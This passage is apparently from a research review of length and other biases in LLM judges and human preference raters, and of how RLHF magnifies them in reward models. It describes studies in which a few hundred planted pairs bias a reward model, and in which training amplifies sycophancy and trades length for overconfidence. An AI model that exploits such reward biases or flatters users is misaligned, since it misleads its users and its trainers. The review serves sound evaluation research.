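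The wording of the critique prompt may have contributed to this. It told the critic to find bias only if there was "clear, specific evidence" and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. A critic that follows this rule has to work out why the judge chose an answer, and relevance is nearly always a plausible reason. With the warning, the judge only had to give citations less weight and didn't have to explain its own motives.

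### Telling models to ignore length

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) come closer to testing a plain ban, because they compared six open models' verdicts with and without an instruction to ignore length and position. On four sets of pairs with human labels, the models agreed with the labels 61.7% of the time with the instruction and 56.8% without it.

That gain of 4.9 points may have little to do with length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram gave no such instruction but showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, agreement was 60.0%. The part of the instruction about position could therefore account for much of the gain. They also report agreement with people but not length bias, so the models may have chosen better without becoming less sensitive to length.

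*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* tested whether invented interviews look more human when one model writes the whole script or when two models play the two parts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of interviews and chose the one less likely to be AI-generated. The two methods produced interviews of different lengths, so the researchers told both judges not to consider conversation length, to protect the comparison between methods.

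They concluded that the ban on favouring longer text was effective. But both judges received the ban, so the only evidence that judges favour longer text without it came from other studies, and that evidence may not apply to both of these judges. On Soumik's padded answers, Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred the longer version, but GPT-4o scored −0.04, which is close to neutral. If GPT-4o was also close to neutral on interviews, it had little or no length bias for the ban to remove.

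The judges slightly preferred shorter interviews but favoured those with longer turns, which is also hard to interpret. They may have followed the instruction literally, ignoring the length of the conversation but still rewarding long turns within it. But interviews written by two models won up to ten times as often as the others, and the analysis doesn't appear to separate the effect of turn length from that of the writing method. If the two-model interviews had longer turns, the judges may have preferred them for some reason other than turn length.

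### Telling a model to be harsh

Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether suggested changes to a website would be useful to a particular kind of visitor. The model was too lenient, approving 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. The researchers tried to correct this bias without describing it to the model. They added a line in capitals telling it to "BE VERY HARSH" and to answer no unless it thought three human annotators would all say yes.

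Agreement with the majority of three human experts rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts had rated only 43 suggestions, so the rise probably comes from about two changed verdicts. Chowdhury and colleagues also seem to have tested the sentence on the same suggestions that revealed the problem, which tends to make a fix look better than it is. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5 made a bigger difference, raising kappa to 0.59.

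The sentence works like a counter-rule, since it pushes against the bias without specifying how far the model should go. It even set a stricter standard than the researchers did, since they counted a suggestion as useful if two of the three experts approved it. This approach makes sense for yes-or-no ratings but would do little for preference labels, because a rater who becomes equally harsh about both responses will still choose the same one.

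### How much the instructions matter at all

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether model raters apply their instructions or mostly rely on their own standards for good writing. They compared three prompts of increasing detail. The first asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second also named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. They measured how closely each model's scores correlated with human scores across eight datasets.

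For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the name of the criterion and 0.469 with the full description, so the one-word name accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The pattern was less consistent for smaller models. The full description raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3's from 0.367 to 0.334.

Murugadoss and colleagues also tested five of the models without instructions, using perplexity as a quality score. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so it is low for text that resembles the model's training data. For Mistral, perplexity correlated slightly better with human scores than the most detailed prompt did (0.324 against 0.311). For fluency, the correlation averaged across models was 0.43 for perplexity and close to 0.31 for each of the three prompts.

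This could mean that models largely ignore detailed instructions. It could also mean that GPT-4 Turbo already understood "logicality" as the human annotators did, so the definition added nothing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give instructions that conflict with what a model would otherwise do, which Murugadoss and colleagues left to future work. Telling a model with a length bias not to consider length is one such instruction. The models in their study are also several generations old, and scored single answers rather than pairs.

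In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how much models' verdicts change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. For example, they asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in one prompt and "accurate" in another. They gave 25 models two wordings for each of 880 items. They also gave each wording twice, because a model can contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same.

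When the models chose the better of two responses, their choices matched 4.5 percentage points less often across two wordings than across two uses of the same wording. The difference was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant passage, 5.7 for judging facts and 18.1 for scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of the effect on coherence came from the number of available scores. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five scores to high and low, the difference fell to 7.4 points. This suggests that wording would matter more for a scale like NVIDIA's, which has six strengths of preference, than for a simple choice between two responses.

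These figures count changed verdicts in either direction, so they don't measure bias. If ten verdicts switch to the longer response and ten to the shorter, length bias stays the same. The figures are still a reason to be cautious about the verbosity warning. Yin and colleagues tested only one wording of it, and a change of a point or so could easily come from an incidental choice of words. The gains of 12 to 24 points on authority bias are much harder to explain that way.

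Writing two instructions with the same meaning is difficult. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, so models that followed both prompts correctly appeared inconsistent. In the new version, they automatically checked features such as the permitted answers, but no independent rater confirmed that the paired instructions require the same judgement. A comparison of wordings about length would also need that independent check.

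### Negative phrasing

Common advice is to tell models what to do instead of what not to do. If it holds for judging, a positive criterion should work better than a ban. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested the advice on writing, where a computer can check whether the model complied. They asked models for answers of an exact length and phrased the requirement in six ways. The table gives the combined results for 11 models, where N is the number of words.

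| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The plain request did 10 points better than the plain ban, but negation can't be the whole explanation, because the best wording contains a double negative. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence that puts the number last, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." In a test of nine models, it succeeded only 36.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the usual positive wording and 33.8% for the worst of the six wordings. The models seem to have responded to the length of the sentence and the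 position of the number as well as to the negative words.

Which model performed best also depended on the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain request but fifth with "Use no word count except N". If judging instructions work the same way, a developer who finds the best wording for one model rater will have to retest that wording after switching to a new model.

Controlling the length of one's own answer is a different task from ignoring the length of someone else's, so this is evidence by analogy. So is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examined why models break instructions not to use a particular word. The instruction partly suppressed the word, which suggests that the model understood the instruction, but the model did not always comply.

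Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether models show the rebound that Wegner found in people. They measured how readily a model would produce X after an instruction such as "do not mention X". They found rebound straight after the instruction, and it grew stronger when they added longer or more meaningful text after it. Repetition helped the model suppress the word. The model's early layers suppressed the forbidden word, but a few components in the middle layers made it more likely again.

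Judging prompts often put their instructions before two long responses, where this kind of rebound would be strongest. Researchers could easily test whether a ban works better after the responses, or both before and after them. But a model rater, like a human one, could attend to length without scoring longer responses higher.

There is also an analogy for irrelevance statements in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026). Models rated how unpleasant a task was, and their ratings fell after they used a tool whose description mentioned strain. To see whether the description was responsible, the researchers combined a positive criterion with a statement of irrelevance, telling the models to report only on task outcomes and treat the tool's language as "cosmetic". Ratings from two of the four models, Gemini and Grok, still fell by about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5 responded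 by not using the tool. Self-ratings are very different from preference labels, though, and have no correct answer to compare with.

### Length inside the model

A model processes every word of a response, so it can't avoid taking in the length. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied what happens to this information in 41 open models. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that tracked length, and removed it while the model was judging. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter responses. Length was therefore affecting the verdicts through a part of the model that researchers can locate.

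Removing the pattern did not make the models agree with people more often, although their activations contained information that could have improved their verdicts. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar, 50 models agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from the models' activations, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter response would have been right 79.9% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

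These results suggest why a ban could fail even when a model has the information it needs. An instruction adds text for the model to process but doesn't remove information about response length from the activations. To comply, the model has to reduce the influence of length before it gives a verdict. In these models, changing the activations could flip the verdict starting a little over halfway through the layers.

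However, Mukherjee and Sitaram don't report whether the length pattern was weaker when they told a model to ignore length. A ban might weaken the pattern, reduce only its effect on the verdict, or do neither. Measuring the pattern with no instruction, with a ban and with an irrelevance statement would show whether the wordings work differently inside the model. The classifier doesn't settle this, because a model can contain useful information without using it in its verdict.

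Developers can't edit a model's activations if they can only use it through a company's website or API. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried a method that doesn't need this access. They asked GPT-4 to score each response's overall quality and then, with a separate prompt, its superficial quality, which includes verbosity and fluency. They then subtracted a share of the second score from the first, so the method didn't require GPT-4 to ignore superficial quality.

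Three versions of the second prompt raised accuracy on one misleading part of LLMBar from 37.3% to between 44.4% and 45.5%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 88.0% to between 82.0% and 83.5%. According to Zhou and colleagues, this trade-off arises because people also value detail and fluency, so removing them entirely removes part of what makes a response good.

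## Human and model raters compared

Testing an instruction's wording on model raters costs far less than testing it on people, so a developer might use models to choose the wording and then give it to human raters. That is safe only if people and models respond similarly to changes in wording, and they may not even start with the same biases. No study appears to have given people and models the same instruction about length and compared their preference labels. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare human and model biases without such an instruction, and from studies that change instructions in other ways.

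### Biases before any instruction about them

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people with reward models and model raters on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as tone, so they had the model rewrite each answer again without the exaggeration and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

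The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40%. The disagreement rate mixes bias with ordinary disagreement. Two raters who each independently choose the exaggerated version half the time will disagree on about half the pairs, even though neither is more biased. A better comparison is how often each kind of rater chose the exaggerated version. For reward models, that rate differed from people's by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

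The gap between human and model raters varied by feature. Models chose answers with lists almost 90% of the time, but most people must have liked the lists too, because reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. Model raters chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A warning about flattery could therefore correct a large bias in those models but perhaps none in people. Length was one of the two features on which model raters differed most from people.

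In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used responses whose lengths differed naturally. Human annotators and twelve model raters compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, the models favoured the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. GPT-4o-mini favoured it 11.3 percentage points more often than the annotators did, and Qwen2.5-7B 1.9 points less often.

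Part of the average gap may come from ties. A tie appears to count as half a choice for each response, so a rater who declares many ties will score close to 50%, however much they like long answers. For example, people called 94.6% of pairs equally safe, and their score for choosing the longer response as safer was 51.0%. Models declared ties much less often. Suppose a person and a model both pick the longer response in 70% of the pairs they decide. If the person declares a tie half the time and the model a quarter of the time, they will score 60% and 65%, a difference almost exactly equal to the gap in the data.

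Ratings of overall quality allow a fairer comparison, since people declared ties on only 13.8% of those pairs. The average gap between models and people for overall quality was 3.2 points, but individual models ranged from 10.2 points above people (GPT-4o-mini) to 5.9 points below (Qwen2.5-7B). The gap was close to zero when the two responses differed in length by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Longer responses may also have had more content, so these figures don't show whether people's or models' preferences were right.

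The results also varied by language. In English, people favoured the longer response 53.9% of the time and models 61.4%. In Hindi, people favoured it 77.0% of the time, slightly more than the models did.

People and models also received different instructions. People completed five training examples, read guidelines with instructions to focus only on the content of the responses, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. They took about 12 minutes per pair. The models were given a short prompt and returned only their verdicts. Neither the English prompts nor the published short version of the guidelines mentions length, but telling people to focus on content may have made them less responsive to length. The instructions could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between people and models.

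No people judged Soumik's padded answers, so the models' length scores on them can't be compared with people's. Two people judged 30 pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the models chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

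With 60 human judgements, the true rate for people could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, even if every judgement was independent. The model at 97% clearly preferred markdown more often than these two people did, but the model at 73% may not have. The result also fits poorly with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that most people preferred lists, as the models did. Soumik recommends making formatting uniform or telling models to disregard it, but none of the nine methods in the study consisted of such an instruction.

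### The same change of wording for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, varied the same instructions in the same ways for people and five open models. The two tasks were rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had a basic prompt and nine variants. Ten people judged each text under each prompt, and each person saw only one version of the prompt per task, repeated before every text. Each model answered 100 times.

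The researchers measured how far each variant shifted the spread of answers from that under the basic prompt. A score of 0 means no shift. For some of the variants, the table shows the range of scores across the five models and whether people's answers shifted significantly.

| Change | Task | Shift in models | Significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "or" in the list of labels | Offensiveness | 0.03–0.10 | No |
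| Labels in capital letters | Offensiveness | 0.11–0.45 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Definitions of the task and each label | Offensiveness | 0.16–0.33 | Yes |
| Seven-point scale instead of five labels | Offensiveness | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |
| Request to be careful | Offensiveness | 0.04–0.15 | No |
| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.04–0.09 | Yes |
| Request for an explanation | Emotion | 0.11–0.23 | No |

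Changing the scale shifted both people's and models' answers. Capital letters shifted some models' answers a lot but had no detectable effect on people's. On the emotion task, the request to be careful significantly shifted people's answers but barely affected the models'. Of all the variants, this request is the closest to a bias warning, although it doesn't name a bias. If the result is real, people may respond to a general appeal for care that has little effect on models.

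This evidence is weak, though. Li and colleagues ran 18 tests on people's answers, so they could expect about one false positive even if no wording had any effect. The request did not significantly change offensiveness ratings. The tests also treat all the answers as independent, although each person judged about 20 texts.

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive than models to spelling mistakes and to the order of the labels. Their tests only partly support this, because misspelt labels significantly shifted people's emotion answers and reversed labels significantly shifted their offensiveness ratings. The shift scores are hard to compare because people's scores are based on ten answers per text and are much noisier than the models' scores, which are based on 100. Replacing "or" with "and" produced a score of 0.31 for people on the offensiveness task, about the same as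 every other variant, so most of that score is probably noise. Recalculating the models' scores from ten answers per text would give a fairer comparison.

They also conclude that people's and models' answers are more alike when both receive the same prompt. Changes to the scale seem to explain much of this. When Llama 3.1 8B used the seven-point scale, its answers were 0.51 away from those of people on the same scale and 0.55 to 0.59 away from those of people with other prompts. But when people were asked to be careful about emotions, asking the model to do the same only reduced the distance from 0.48 to 0.47. An extra sentence about length would not change the answer options, so giving it to both people and models might not bring their answers much closer.

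Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues published an earlier comparison in 2024 that used survey questions. According to Li and colleagues, it found that commercial models were sensitive to changes that hardly affected people's answers. None of this research used preference labels, and the five models in the Bamberg experiment are small or old by current standards.

### Edits that only the models saw

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether a model meant to reproduce human scores should get the same instructions as the human raters. They took human scores from existing datasets of student essays and chatbot responses, then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score the same texts with the original instructions and with edited ones. The edits added background information and three scored examples, and put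 each criterion in a separate request.

The table shows agreement on one set of persuasive essays, measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of texts. Tau is 1 if they always agree on the order and 0 if there is no relationship. Each criterion was in a separate request in both conditions, so the only difference is the added background and examples.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original → edited | Llama, original → edited |
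|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 → 0.552 | 0.552 → 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.497 → 0.544 | 0.547 → 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 → 0.553 | 0.559 → 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 → 0.472 | 0.491 → 0.487 |

The same additions brought GPT-4o's ratings closer to people's on every criterion and moved Llama's significantly further away on three of them. On the other two sets of essays, GPT-4o also improved on every criterion, while Llama changed little. A developer who tuned the instructions on GPT-4o and then used them with Llama would have made some scores worse.

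These results show that a model can match human scores better when its instructions differ from the ones people had than when the wording is identical. They can't show how people would respond to the edits, because only models saw the edited instructions.

Both people and models went through one larger change, from an overall score to a checklist. Three experts rated from 1 to 5 how well each chatbot response followed the user's instructions, and also answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement. Kendall's tau between the experts' overall ratings and their checklist results was 0.534. GPT-4o was more consistent than the experts when each question came in a separate request (0.640), but less consistent when all the questions came in one request (0.455).

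A bigger problem with the single request was that GPT-4o's answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Its agreement with the experts on the checklist was only 0.167, compared with 0.464 for separate requests. Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of a response influenced the later answers. Hosking and colleagues suspected the same effect in crowdworkers who marked irrelevant responses down for factual errors.

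The instructions for the persuasive essays also contain a real example of telling raters to ignore a feature. They tell raters not to mark an essay down for bad spelling, punctuation or grammar, because students had only 45 minutes and could have corrected such errors in a later draft. Raters can accept this reason without believing that errors reveal nothing about a student's ability. A designer could explain a rule about length in the same way, for example by saying that the developer will shorten the responses later.

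People and models both had this rule when they gave overall scores, but no group scored without it, so its effect is unknown. GPT-4o agreed with people less on these essays (0.437) than on the other two sets (0.695 and 0.629). This could be because trained human raters followed the rule and GPT-4o did not, but these essays also had a more complicated scoring guide, which could explain the difference too. Researchers could test the rule by correcting the spelling and grammar in half of the essays. If raters follow it, the corrections shouldn't raise the scores.

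### Why their responses might differ

Several explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested any of them with instructions about length.

The simplest explanation is that people forget the instructions. A model processes the whole instruction again with every request and doesn't get tired, while a person may read it once and then judge from memory. In the Bamberg experiment, the prompt came before every text and the researchers encouraged people to read it each time, but they acknowledged that some may have stopped once they knew the task. They did not test this, but they could have checked whether a change of wording affected people's first few answers more than their last few. GPT-4o's checklist answers suggest that models lose some of this advantage when they make many judgements in one request.

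Another explanation is that people form their own view of what the task is for. In the driving game, participants in the control group already favoured the path with the best possible final score, and a question that asked for better decision-making changed little. But models may also apply fixed standards of quality. When GPT-4o scored essays with an overall guide and then with separate criteria, tau between the two sets of scores was between 0.75 and 0.88, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. This comparison favours GPT-4o because different people used the two guides, but the results don't suggest that models change their standards more readily than people when the instructions change.

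A model might also treat any mention of length as a sign that length matters. This is worth checking because Mann and colleagues found that forbidding a word could make a model more likely to produce it, although their models were writing rather than judging. A researcher could add a neutral sentence, such as "The two responses may differ in length," and measure whether length bias rises in people, in models or in both. The models in *PRIMEAPE* favoured longer responses even though their English prompts did not mention length, so the bias can occur without a mention, but a mention could strengthen it.

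Finally, the same instruction can leave people and models with different biases because their biases differed before they received it. In a hypothetical case, people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time and a model chooses it 70% of the time. An instruction that lowers both rates by 10 points would make people neutral but leave the model biased. A stronger instruction that lowers both by 20 points would make the model neutral but reduce people's rate to 40%, a bias against length. If a study reported only the final rates, readers could mistake this for a difference in how well people and models follow instructions. Researchers should therefore first measure the bias of both kinds of rater without the instruction.

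### Choosing a wording for people, models or both

A developer can't assume that a wording tuned on models will work on people, or the reverse. Testing it on more models is of limited help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The five best model raters in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. An instruction to ignore length that works on all five therefore has weaker evidence behind it than five independent successes would provide.

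Model raters are still useful for narrowing the choice of wording. Testing on them is cheap and can show that a sentence changes verdicts it should not affect, such as those on pairs of equally long responses, or that two phrasings of the same rule have opposite effects. A sentence that fails such a test is worth reviewing before human raters see it. But a wording that fails with models might still work with people, as the request to be careful might have, so it makes sense to include one or two of the rejected wordings in the human trial.

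A direct test of whether people and models respond differently would be affordable. Suppose a ban reduces how often people choose the longer response from 70% to 60%, but lowers a model's rate by only 4 points. The researcher can measure the model's change almost exactly by collecting enough verdicts, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the estimate of people's change. Detecting the 6-point difference between the two changes with 80% power would take about 980 independent human judgements with the ban and 980 without it. If each person judges 50 pairs and the correlation is 0.05, as before, that means about 68 people in each group.

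Until someone runs such a test, a developer who combines human and model labels should record which kind of rater gave each label, so that they can measure length bias separately for each kind. Otherwise, an instruction that worked only on people could appear to have worked moderately well on everyone. Changing the proportion of model labels would also change the overall bias, even if the wording stayed the same.

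## Overcorrection, displaced biases and what reward models learn

Suppose a new instruction reduces how often raters choose the longer of two equally good responses from 70% to 55%. Training can still turn the slight preference that remains in the labels into a strong one in the language model.

### How training magnifies a small preference

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Training a language model against those scores lengthened its answers from 100 tokens to 230.

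They also compared scores before and after training among answers of similar length, and attributed only 2% of the improvement to anything besides length. That figure is uncertain because few answers from the two stages were similar in length. In a second run, which kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

Length probably dominated because it was easy to learn. The reward model predicted human choices only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little about what made answers good. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. These were small models from 2023, and newer reward models can behave differently.

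Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain the second step, in which the language model trains against the reward model. Their paper is about sycophancy, but their main proof covers any trait of a response, including length. In the idealised version of training that they analyse:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the model close to its starting point. A trait becomes more common if responses with it tend to have higher values of exp(β × score).

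Suppose half of a model's responses are long, the short ones are just as good, and the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly. After training, the odds that the model gives a long response equal the raters' odds of choosing the longer response, raised to the power β.

| Raters choose the longer response | Long responses after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 99% | >99.9% |
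| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |

Singhal and colleagues' standard setting corresponds to a β of 25, although real training only approximates the formula. An instruction that reduces raters' preference for long responses from 70% to 55% is clearly worth having, but at a β of 10 the model would still write long responses 88% of the time. The last row shows that training magnifies overcorrection in the same way.

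In the formula, a confusing instruction that halved every difference in score would have the same effect as halving β. The model would drift less towards longer responses but also improve less in quality.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if stress from working conditions pushes many raters' judgements in the same direction, the shift survives averaging and can enter the reward model. They propose a way to look for this effect but haven't yet tested it. The same reasoning applies to instructions, since all raters on a project usually read the same ones.

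### A few hundred biased labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data a reward model needs to learn a bias. They removed every pair that contained a list from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected response was the same text without the list. They tested the reward model on 200 new pairs of responses that differed only in whether they had a list.

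Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the list 51% of the time. It chose the list 71.5% of the time when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. Adding the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Language models trained against a biased reward model used more lists and bold text. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring the language model's latest responses than when it scored one large batch in advance.

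A few raters who skip the instructions probably would not spoil a dataset so easily. Zhang and colleagues had removed all the other lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. Almost every ordinary pair differs in length, so careful raters' labels would give plenty of evidence against a length bias. The experiment is close to a worst case and is more relevant to features that appear rarely, such as emojis or invented citations.

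### Reward models that penalise length

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

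An older model barely distinguished right from wrong when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias. They were more accurate when the correct answer was concise, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. If the padding introduced mistakes, some of their bias against padded answers was justified.

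The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the paper suggests that this curation caused the overcorrection. Nobody changed the instructions that raters read, so the result shows that trying to remove length bias can leave a reward model with the reverse bias, but not that an instruction would do so.

One test isn't enough to detect overcorrection. One of the newer models that penalised padding in maths still tended to score longer responses higher on a general benchmark (a correlation of 0.27), where longer responses may have been better. A developer who looked only at the benchmark could conclude that the model still favoured length and correct it further, which would worsen the overcorrection in maths.

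### When one bias replaces another

Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution and produce it in a controlled experiment. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a reward model and subtracted points for every token it wrote. They compared no penalty with two penalty sizes, training four models for each.

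| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. That explains the rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in trivia accuracy, which may have happened because the model had less room to work out its answers.

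The penalty was also extreme. At the largest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered a response's score by eight points, and a response eight points behind on the Bradley-Terry scale has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning. *One Bias After Another* had also found that this reward model, among others, penalised verbosity in maths. An instruction to raters would penalise length much less, so these numbers don't predict its effect.

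Lamparth and colleagues also proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show whether the correction worked. Training changes what the language model writes, and the reward model may have a bias that matters only for those new responses. In their proof, the same reward model, correction and test results lead to success with one starting language model, to substitution with another and to overcorrection with a third. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train language models with and without the correction, or select the best-scoring of several responses with and without it, and compare the quality and other features of the results. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported information to do this.

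### What raters might reward instead of length

Nobody appears to have tested whether an instruction about length makes raters lean more on formatting or tone. It could happen in two ways.

In the first, raters' other biases stay the same but determine more of the verdicts. Suppose length alone would lead raters to choose the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, and formatting alone would lead them to choose the one with a list 60% of the time. These are log-odds of 0.85 and 0.41. If one response is longer and the other has the list, the difference of 0.44 means the longer one wins 61% of the time. If an instruction removes the length bias completely, the response with the list wins 60% of the time, even though raters' preference for lists hasn't changed.

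In the second case, raters come to care more about the other feature. A rater who can't use length to decide a close pair still has to choose, and a confident tone or neat headings offer another quick way to do so. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers trusted an authoritative tone despite instructions to look for errors, so giving raters a positive criterion may not prevent this.

Length can also be tied to the substance of a response, such as whether it takes the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Disagreeing tactfully takes more words, so raters who penalise length could end up rewarding flattery.

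A developer who changes an instruction about length should therefore measure the other known biases (formatting, confidence, authority, position and sycophancy) before and after the change. Pairs that differ in only one feature, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would work for most of them. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in how often raters choose the formatted version takes about 350 independent judgements in each group, by the formula given earlier. Testing six biases, including length, would take about 2,100 in each group. With six tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, so the developer would need to repeat the test after a single surprising result.

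Measuring the labels is not enough, because an instruction also changes the reward model. The warning about fixed test sets probably applies to the reward model too. The safest check is to train a small model on each set of labels and examine what it writes.

### Alternatives to an instruction

Developers can also keep the instructions unchanged and correct for length afterwards. The simplest way is to discard pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this with WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The method worked much better with technical questions from Stack Exchange. Accuracy still fell, from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting language model wrote shorter answers, which simulated raters preferred to those from standard training 57% of the time. Discarding pairs also loses a lot of data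 when the feature is common. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their pairs to remove bold text and lists.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create length-matched pairs instead. If a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, they generate rewrites of A that keep its meaning but match B's length. If the reward model prefers B to most of these rewrites, they conclude that length caused the original preference and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also create worse responses of the same length as the original, to train the reward model to respond to content.

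The method assumes that rewriting can change a response's length without changing its meaning, and that any preference between responses of equal length reflects their content. The second assumption is doubtful because responses of equal length can still differ in formatting and tone. The method also uses a reward model to reverse human labels without asking the raters.

Length-controlled win rates, such as AlpacaEval's, use regression to adjust for length. They need no new labels, but they correct only the evaluation, not the training data. Hu and colleagues instead compare answers in the same length range, which requires reference answers of several lengths. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length-controlled win rates don't show whether confidence or other features have changed.

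Researchers can apply similar corrections to the reward model itself. Zhao and colleagues fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, then remove it. But a correction fitted to all prompts together can fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a similar published method on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a larger bias than before.

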